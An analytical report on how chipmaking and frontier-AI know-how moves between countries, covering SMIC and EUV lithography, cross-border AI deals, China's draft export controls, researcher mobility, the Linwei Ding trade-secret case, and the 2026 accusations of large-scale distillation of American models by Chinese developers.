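Samsung covered 13 years of the industry's progress in nine years. SMIC took ten years to cover nine years of progress, so it has roughly kept pace with TSMC without catching up. Some of the dates mark the first working chips and others the start of mass production, and a shift of one year either way would change several rows.

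The 2025 row makes SMIC look more advanced than it is. N+3, its third version of a 7-nanometre process, packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6 but lacks the performance and efficiency of modern processes, according to *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026). *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown of the Huawei phone processor made with N+3 also found a large efficiency gap. By the end of 2025 TSMC had moved three generations past 7 nanometres, to 5, 3 and 2.

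TSMC also leads firms that governments have not cut off. Intel led the industry for decades and can buy any machine it wants, but *TSMC's 2nm lead widens, Intel 14A slips beyond 2030* (Chang, 2026) reports an analyst's view that Intel's next major process will come years late.

### Lithography

SMIC reached 7 nanometres with imported machines, but it cannot import the ones it needs to go much further. A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto the wafer with light, and finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the best of these, called immersion machines, put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Fabs can print finer patterns with them by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and ruins more chips. Newer machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells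 them.

An EUV machine costs about $250 million and weighs 180 tons. It fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, making a plasma at 200,000 degrees that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors that the German company Carl Zeiss takes months to produce then focus the light. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips came in 2019, even with Zeiss and other suppliers working on the problem and the world's best chip makers testing the results.

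The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, and ASML told Reuters that it has never sold one there. In 2022 the American government greatly widened its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and the Dutch later restricted some DUV machines. China still buys less advanced machines and accounted for about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026.

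In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built an EUV prototype early that year, citing two people with knowledge of the project. Former ASML engineers had made it by reverse engineering. Many of them were Chinese-born and recently retired, and they worked under false names on the project, which Huawei coordinates. Recruits from abroad were offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). About a hundred recent graduates took apart and reassembled components while cameras filmed their desks. The project took some parts from old ASML machines it had bought second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries.

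The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips. It was many times larger than ASML's machine, and its weakest point was the optics, because the project could not get mirrors like Zeiss's. The sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the hired engineers, who knew how it worked. The case clearly shows that hired engineers can bring knowledge of a machine but not the factories that make its parts.

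The government wanted chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. That would be five years after the prototype, whereas ASML took 18. Jeff Koch, an analyst who used to work for ASML, said that China had the advantage of knowing that commercial EUV is possible. Mansfield found that copying a product took, on average, 70% of the innovator's time. At that rate China would need nearly 13 years, which would put the first chips in about 2038. The ratio is only a rough check on the target, because it comes from American products of the 1970s and covers development from the start rather than from a prototype. It suggests, though, that 2030 would be unusually fast for an imitator.

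Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that China began making its own immersion DUV machines in July 2026. The state-owned company Aishengna planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, but Potkin's source said the machines were still far from matching ASML's. ASML introduced its first immersion machines in the mid-2000s, so China is about 20 years late, compared with about five years for SMIC's chips. In *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, James (2026) compares the five machines a year with ASML's 130. James also reports much stronger sales by Chinese makers of etching and deposition tools, so the weakness is concentrated in lithography.

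In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source and said that 90% of its components were Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. ASML's commercial sources run at 250 watts or more, and a weaker source exposes fewer wafers an hour. The experts interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubted that China would have a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thought that such announcements might be meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. South Korean experts have some interest in China's failure, but Mansfield's ratio also gives about ten years.

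It's hard to say how much the controls have done. Reuters' sources said the controls had slowed China for years and limited Huawei's output of advanced chips. SMIC's lag in the table grew by only a year after 2022, though a lag in years doesn't measure how many good chips a fab can make or at what cost. The controls also gave Chinese fabs a reason to buy Chinese tools they would otherwise have ignored, which gives the toolmakers more practice. Even mediocre machines from Aishengna would be useful to SMIC if Western governments stopped the servicing of its foreign ones.

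## Partnerships, licences and staff moves in frontier AI

Chinese chip makers learned by licensing foreign processes and by hiring engineers who had run them. AI companies also sign cross-border partnerships, and their researchers change employers often. But the partnerships have mostly given the local partner the use of a model rather than the know-how to build one. An American company's purchase of a start-up founded in China was the boldest recent attempt to buy know-how across a border.

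### What the local partner receives

In February 2025 OpenAI and the Japanese technology group SoftBank announced an equally owned joint venture to sell OpenAI's models to large Japanese companies. SoftBank also said its group companies would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products. The equal split resembles the Chinese car ventures after 1994, but SoftBank's staff work on sales and on connecting the models to customers' documents and software. The companies announced no transfer of weights or training methods, so SoftBank gets a service and a share in reselling it.

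Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, in April 2024. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. Smith said in an interview the next month that a second phase could include exporting model weights, though he gave no firm timetable. In November 2025 Microsoft said it was using chips in the Emirates to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, still as a hosted service.

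Stargate UAE, which OpenAI announced in May 2025, is a data centre complex in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt. G42 is building it for OpenAI and the American software company Oracle to operate. If OpenAI serves its models from there, a copy of the weights will be on Emirati soil but under OpenAI's control. The Emirates will not be able to run the models independently unless that control fails.

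The Emirates got closer to training know-how through a smaller deal. In 2023 a G42 subsidiary and a university in Abu Dhabi trained Jais, an Arabic and English model, with the American chip company Cerebras, and local staff took part in the training itself. Jais had 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), which was far from the frontier even then. That fits the older evidence that owners share lagging technology more readily than their newest.

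| Deal | What the local side receives | Can it run a frontier model by itself? | Does it learn to train one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and SoftBank, Japan | A service, and half of the company that resells it | No | No |
| Microsoft and G42 | Cloud services and investment, with weights as a later possibility | Not so far | Little |
| Stargate UAE | A data centre that foreign companies operate | No | Little |
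| G42 and Cerebras (Jais) | A small model and experience of training it | No | Yes, well below the frontier |

### Meta and Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer. Its parent company started in Beijing and moved its headquarters to Singapore around mid-2025, according to the news site NeuronFeed. Meta completed its purchase of the company in December 2025 for about $2 billion, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). By March 2026, roughly 100 Manus employees had moved into Meta's Singapore offices, and one of the founders reported directly to Meta's chief operating officer.

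Manus built its agent on top of other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. It knew how to make such a model plan a long task, use tools and recover from mistakes. It could not have taught American model developers how to train a frontier model, and they did not need a Chinese company to do so. The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China's block* describes the purchase as a team plus its technology. Meta chose to take in the people as well as the code, much as the Swedish firms in Kogut and Zander's survey kept their hardest-to-teach know-how inside the company.

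China's commerce ministry said on 8 January that it would look into Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus. Although Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore, China's planning agency blocked the deal on 27 April in a one-line decision and ordered the parties to undo it. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) attributes the decision to apparent concern about the transfer of advanced technology.

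In *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (2026), Gordon notes that it was unclear how Meta could unwind a purchase it had already completed. Meta took some steps in June, when it cut Manus off from its internal data systems and told its staff to stop using the product, according to Tolomia's *Meta is unwinding its $2 billion AI acquisition* (2026). Meta can return shares, code and customer accounts, but not what its engineers learned while working beside the Manus team for at least some weeks. Nobody outside Meta can say how much they learned.

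### Why a hosted service teaches less than a car plant

Volkswagen's venture in Shanghai made its cars with local workers. Bai and colleagues found that staff moves accounted for about a third of what the Chinese partners learned.

An AI model is usually made in a different country from the data centre that serves it, by a developer who spends many months choosing data, running the training and correcting the results. The data centre receives a finished file and uses it to produce answers. Local technicians learn about power supply, cooling, networks and replacing failed chips. Those skills would help a country build its own computing clusters, but not decide what to train on them. Lessons from running the service at scale, such as how to answer more requests with the same chips, go mainly to whoever operates it.

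Suppliers, the other route measured in the car industry, also spread little knowledge in frontier AI. The main suppliers to an AI data centre are large foreign companies such as Nvidia, which already sell to many customers and do not need to learn from the local partner.

Reselling a model builds some local skill. Engineers who adapt one to a bank's records learn what it gets wrong and how to test it, which adds to the country's absorptive capacity, in Cohen and Levinthal's sense. A customer can also try distillation, training its own model on the outputs of the developer's model, though developers' terms usually forbid this. The local side would learn far more if the developer trained new models there and hired local researchers to help. None of the announcements about Japan or the Emirates included such a commitment.

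### Customers the developers refuse

China obtained car and train technology in exchange for access to its huge market, but it cannot strike the same bargain with the leading American AI developers, because they do not sell there. In July 2024 OpenAI cut off access from China to its API, the interface through which other software sends requests to its models. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and refused service to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries Anthropic doesn't serve. A Chinese group's majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore therefore cannot buy Claude.

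Such a rule stops open purchases more reliably than disguised ones, since a customer can hide its ownership or buy through an intermediary. It also costs the developer revenue. The Chinese customers it turns away can still use good models made in China, and their business goes to Chinese developers who might otherwise have lost it to American competitors.

### China's draft controls of October 2026

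On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The other 17 are in biomedicine and solar power. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) also lists chip design among the areas the draft covers. The ministry took comments until 15 November.

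According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft bans outright the export of core technology for large models trained on sensitive state data, and for agents that serve defence, central government work or critical information systems. It also bans exports of AI that writes and mutates malicious code. AI that helps people find security flaws falls into a milder category that requires an export licence.

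For ordinary commercial models, the treatment depends on how the technology leaves China. A ministry spokesman explained the distinctions to the reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*:

| What the Chinese company does with a restricted technology | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers the model to foreigners through an API, a website, an app or online software | Outside the controls |
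| Puts a lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Uses technology already public through open release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Releases the technology as open source | Near-automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud or in its own computing centre abroad | Near-automatic licence |
| Does joint research using resources abroad | Near-automatic licence |
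| Installs the model locally abroad in other ways | Licence needed |

The ministry asks whether restricted technology leaves China, so in practice it mainly wants to check deals that let foreigners run a model themselves, not deals that only let them use one.

Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register before each export. This applies to sales of intellectual property and to licences for use abroad. It also applies when the owner or actual controller of a technology in China becomes a foreign entity. A sale like that of Manus would therefore be covered if the technology were still in China at the time. The exporter must state the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value.

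Registration has not been a high barrier so far. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax, two of the best-known Chinese developers, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Both could already serve foreign users. An account linked to state television said that companies can keep selling "as usual" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

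If the ministry adopts the draft in this form, it will do little to slow the spread of Chinese open-weight models, since models already released are exempt and new ones get a licence almost on request. Beijing's new power to refuse a licence would be the larger change. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that officials had already talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Forecasts that assume a steady supply of downloadable Chinese models should therefore include some chance that it stops.

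### Where the researchers go

DeepSeek surprised American developers in January 2025 with R1, a strong model that it released openly. Its staff are therefore a useful test of how much a country that is behind in AI needs people trained in the leading one. In a 2025 study for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's five main papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. Nearly a quarter had spent some time at an American institution, and most of those had gone back to China.

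Counting authors gives equal weight to the person who had the central idea and the person who cleaned the data, and publication records can miss a short job abroad. The returnees could therefore have mattered more than their numbers suggest. Even so, a company where most researchers never left China did not depend on hiring from American laboratories the way SMIC depended on engineers from TSMC.

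Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, looked at the same movement from the other end. They followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were working at American universities or companies in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still doing research at American institutions. If the chance of leaving was the same each year, that chance was

1 − 0.87^(1/6) ≈ 0.023,

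or about 2.3% a year. An earlier study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, gives nearly the same rate for a broader group. Nine in ten Chinese nationals who finished AI doctorates in the United States, up to 2018, stayed at least five years, which implies that about 2.1% left each year.

These low rates are compatible with rapid growth in China's AI talent. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, counted where researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, worked. Among the top fifth of researchers, the share working in China rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022. Most of that rise must have come not from people who had settled in America but from people who trained in China and stayed, or who returned straight after their studies and so never entered Sheehan and Zhuang's sample.

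The rate also gives little indication of who leaves. Wu Yonghui took charge of ByteDance's model research in 2025 after 17 years at Google, and Yao Shunyu, who had worked on agents at OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist that December. Two moves like these barely change the rate, but a research director can redirect the work of hundreds of colleagues.

Both governments have since made movement harder. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. That September the American government imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers need to work there. Both measures tend to increase the share of Chinese researchers working in China. Sheehan and Zhuang's count ends too early to show the measures' full effect.

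Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a less interventionist foreign policy, argues that American restrictions weaken America's supply of talent more than they hurt China. The stay rates support the point about American talent, because when nine in ten of the best students remain, restricting entry mainly keeps out people who would have worked for American laboratories. The DeepSeek study fits the point about China, since those who stay there can evidently find good training.

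### The Ding case

American prosecutors have taken one prominent case of a departing AI engineer through a full trial. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, he began copying confidential files, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He copied thousands of pages describing the chips, machines and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to train such models. Prosecutors said its documents described copying and upgrading Google's computing platform for Chinese needs (Business Today, 2026).

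A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice's announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, called the theft a "calculated breach of trust". In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would, but upheld the theft counts. He described the thefts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

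On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*) also reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today gives the figure as $25,000. In October the American government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

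The verdict established that Ding stole trade secrets, but not that anyone in China built anything with them. A start-up would have been a long way from using the documents Ding took. Google's training system runs on chips that Google designs and specialised factories make for it, so the start-up would also have needed the chips and a team able to run thousands of them together. The documents might have been more useful to a large Chinese company that already designed its own chips and ran its own clusters, because its engineers could have checked their designs against Google's.

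The punishment is lighter than the seven-year sentence a Seoul court gave the former Samsung manager who passed memory-chip secrets to CXMT. It will probably deter some employees from copying files, but it doesn't affect engineers who resign without taking any files and still remember a good deal.

### How long a researcher's knowledge stays useful

When Liang Mong-song joined SMIC, it was about four years behind TSMC. An engineer who lost a year between leaving TSMC and becoming productive at SMIC would still have brought about three years of knowledge that SMIC lacked. Frontier AI moves much faster, so losing a year would erase more of an engineer's advantage.

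As a rough rule, the time a new employer can save by learning a rival's current methods from a researcher it hires is at most the rival's lead minus the time that passes before the new employer can act on that knowledge. If the new employer is six months behind, and the researcher needs two months to change jobs and another two to get colleagues to test the ideas, the saving is at most two months. A one-year ban on joining a competitor would eliminate that saving. Google DeepMind has reportedly used such bans for some staff in Britain, but California, where many of the leading laboratories are, does not enforce them.

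The rule understates what a researcher brings. The researcher knows about work that the leader has not released, so the relevant lead is longer than the gap between published models. Some knowledge also stays useful for a long time, such as which expensive experiments failed and how to judge which new experiments are worth scaling up. The follower needs enough chips to use this knowledge.

Much technical knowledge also becomes public without anyone changing jobs, though American developers have grown more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data and training method, and the company revealed little about how it trained o1, the reasoning model it showed in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek published its training method for R1, a similar reasoning model, and research groups in several countries reproduced parts of the method within weeks. Once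 a capable laboratory publishes a method, others don't need to hire its staff to learn it. Chinese developers have published a good deal, so American laboratories benefit as well.

Papers rarely give the exact mix of training data, the settings that kept a long training run stable, or the runs that failed. Large companies pay heavily to hire people who know these details. In 2024 Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and hired most of its staff. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a similar deal with Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Microsoft and Google were buying these people's future work rather than a leader's secrets, so the prices overstate what a follower could learn from one departing employee.

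## Training a model on a rival's outputs

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. They can collect these outputs by sending the teacher questions and keeping the answers, so they don't need its weights, code or staff, and they can work from another country. In 2026 American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of doing this on a very large scale. Few people in the dispute doubt that distillation works, but they disagree about how much of China's progress comes from it.

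### How distillation works

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) described how to transfer much of a large, slow model's skill to a small one that takes less computation to run. The method trains the small model on the large model's probabilities as well as its answers.

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability. If the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", the teacher (the model being copied) might give Canberra a raw score of 4, Sydney 2 and Melbourne 0. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives about 87%, 12% and 2%. An ordinary training text contains only the word Canberra. The teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne, so each example carries more information. Dividing the scores by a temperature above 1 before converting them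 makes the small probabilities larger. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%.

Training adjusts a model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. *Knowledge Distillation for Singing Voice Detection* (2020) uses the standard loss for distillation:

*L* = (1 − λ) · CE(*y*, *p*) + λ · *T*² · KL(*q*ₜ, *p*ₜ)

Here *y* is the correct answer, *p* is the student's probabilities, and *q*ₜ and *p*ₜ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature *T*. CE, the cross-entropy, is large when the student gives the correct answer a low probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart *q*ₜ and *p*ₜ are, and is zero when they match. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student imitates the teacher rather than fits the correct answers. The factor *T*² offsets the effect of a higher temperature, which weakens the teacher's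 influence on training by about that much. Hinton and colleagues kept the correct answers in the loss because a small student can't match its teacher exactly, and it helps if its errors lean towards the correct answers.

Customers of a closed model usually can't use this loss, because the service returns text without the full probabilities. They train the student on the text instead, as if the teacher's words were the correct answers. In the example, the student would see Canberra but not the probabilities the teacher gave Sydney and Melbourne. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, therefore argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" is a better name for what developers now do with rivals' models. The most useful text is the reasoning the teacher writes before its final answer. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped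 showing users its Gemini models' reasoning because it feared distillation.

### Whose model it is

Developers routinely distil their own models. Google distils its larger Gemini models into its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models, according to the policy researcher Helen Toner (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes the technique as common in this year's frontier training. A developer that owns the teacher model has access to its output probabilities and can run it as often as the developer's chips allow.

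A company may also have the right to train on another company's model outputs. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, trained its Inkling model partly on outputs from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Companies can ask for permission to train on closed models, much as Taiwan's ITRI bought RCA's chip process. Anthropic's terms restrict training a competing system without its consent, and OpenAI's restrict training one, with some exceptions. Toner notes that most people in the field accept academic distillation of commercial models if the researchers aren't building a competing product.

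The 2026 dispute is about companies that broke a provider's terms by distilling its closed model to build a competitor. The training step is the same as in the permitted cases, but the provider has not agreed to it and earns only what it normally charges for the answers.

### What passes to the student

A student model learns the teacher's behaviour on the kinds of task the developer sampled. If the prompts are all about repairing software, it gets better at repairing software and may not improve at anything else. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns that concentrated on coding, using software tools and multi-step tasks, the areas where Anthropic considered Claude most distinctive.

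Models trained on the answers of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 are a clear example of how much one model can learn from another. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares R1 with four versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained this way, using the MATH, AIME and GPQA benchmarks. MATH and AIME are sets of competition mathematics problems, and AIME is the harder of the two. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four choices each.

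| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the ones R1 uses for any one word; the whole model is much larger. The smallest student scores only 13 points below R1 on MATH but 51 points below it on AIME, and its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Judging by MATH alone would therefore greatly overstate how much of R1's ability the much smaller model acquired.

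A 2026 experiment with an even smaller student found the same unevenness. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained a model with fewer than a billion parameters to summarise and classify text. It measured how much of the distance between the untrained student and the teacher the training had closed:

gap closed = (student after training − student before) / (teacher − student before)

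The student model closed 92% of the gap with its teacher in summary length but 12% of the gap in faithfulness, meaning whether a summary stuck to its source. These percentages become unreliable when teacher and student start close together, but the difference makes sense because a student can copy the form of an answer more easily than the reading of the source that produced it.

More answers from a better teacher model don't always improve the student. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that distillation gave consistent gains on 11 tasks in one set-up and 10 in another. On some other tasks, at least one student did worse after distillation than before. On tasks where distillation worked badly, stronger teachers gave no consistent advantage.

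*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes a student model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on the outputs of a teacher, a procedure that called a model between 3 and 85 times per problem. The teacher improved almost every time it made more calls, but the student's results showed no clear trend. Changing the mix of data, training for longer and adjusting more of the student's parameters all left it well below the teacher. A student with 4 billion parameters then overtook the teacher. A follower therefore can't make up for a small student by improving the training method, and a larger student needs more chips.

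The 4-billion-parameter result also shows that a teacher is not a strict ceiling. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026), a theoretical analysis, helps to explain why. It splits the student's error on the real task into three parts:

student's error = imitation error + teacher's error + correlation term

A student model that imitates its teacher perfectly has exactly the teacher's error. An imperfect student can do better if its departures from the teacher happen to correct some of the teacher's mistakes. Hinton and colleagues gave this reason for keeping the correct answers in the training loss. A developer that has only the teacher's text and no independent way to check it cannot push the student towards such corrections.

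Reinforcement learning provides such a check. The model attempts a task many times, a program tests each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The student must make these attempts itself, so a rival's answers can't replace them. Lambert notes that generating the attempts takes most of the computing power. A developer therefore needs its own chips, along with tasks, test programs and a training system that runs them at scale. A rival's model can supply some of the tasks, but not the chips or the training system. Anthropic says that some distillers aimed to generate tens of thousands of tasks with Claude. Reinforcement learning also lets a model get beyond the examples it started with.

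### The accusations

The accusations came in quick succession, first from companies and then from the American government:

| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| February | OpenAI, in a letter to the House of Representatives | DeepSeek | Repeated attempts to distil frontier models |
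| 23 April | White House | China | Theft of American laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale |
| June | Anthropic, in a letter to senators | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million exchanges from April to June, through 25,000 accounts |
| 22 July | Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser | Moonshot AI | Covert distillation of Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 |
| 8 September | Three security agencies | Six companies | "Industrial-scale" campaigns since at least late 2024 |

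Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) traces much of this sequence. The April memo appears in Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026). The figures for Alibaba come from Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) reported the charge against Moonshot.

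MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges Anthropic counted in February, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic used technical records to attribute each campaign to a company, and in Moonshot's case it matched those records to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

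In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory that adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic named in February. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but call it the "core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek got from American models.

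Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, while GPT-5 came out that August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek could have used those two for later updates or other models, but not for the original R1.

### The replies

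The accused companies have said little. Alibaba had not answered Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in June. The report quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the charges an attempt to "kick away the ladder". His argument concerned American motives more than what Alibaba had done.

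A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, gave a more specific answer. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported his joke that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 1 July and Moonshot launched K3 on 15 July. Fifteen days is far too short to train such a model from scratch, and Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, also thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. But the dates aren't a complete defence, because a company that can switch teacher models within a day, as MiniMax did, could add some examples from Fable 5 late in training. The agencies also accuse Moonshot of distilling several older Claude models.

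At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation to American officials as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. This account comes from AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

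Those documents show that some researchers distilled American models openly. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and building 10,750 bilingual examples to train a version of Qwen. The team warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. Alibaba's researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. These projects show that the practice is ordinary in China, but they were tiny compared with the campaigns that Anthropic described, so they don't show how much the leading companies have benefited from it.

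### What the law forbids

Distillation isn't illegal in itself. A provider can sue for breach of contract if a rival breaks its terms, but enforcing a judgment in China may be as hard as it was for ASML. Copyright is unlikely to help because, as experts cited by Shen pointed out, a model's output is not copyrighted.

Trade-secret law offers a more plausible basis for a lawsuit. Toner suggests that if distillation lets a company recreate a competitor's training data, a court might treat this as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. But American federal law doesn't count reverse engineering as improper, so the outcome would depend largely on whether a company that broke the competitor's terms or hid its identity could still rely on that exception. A Chinese specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines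 distillation.

American companies disagree about new restrictions. On 24 July Nvidia published a letter, which Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face co-signed, urging policymakers not to confuse a normal development method with unauthorised data collection. Nvidia sells chips to many developers, and Meta used distillation to train the open-weight model it released in August. OpenAI and Anthropic, which pressed for action, sell access to the models that others distil.

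### How much it contributes

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner considers the evidence of Chinese distillation strong but thinks distillation is probably not the main factor.

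The security agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is a poor measure of effect, but it allows a rough calculation. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (pieces of words) per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. At the same rate, Alibaba's 29 million exchanges would come to 290 to 725 billion. By comparison, the examples used to fine-tune Olmo 3 came to 20 billion. Lambert accepts that data in such amounts could meaningfully improve a model. DeepSeek's exchanges would come to at most about 4 billion tokens, which Lambert considers negligible for a new large model, although Epoch AI notes that roughly that much is enough to distil R1.

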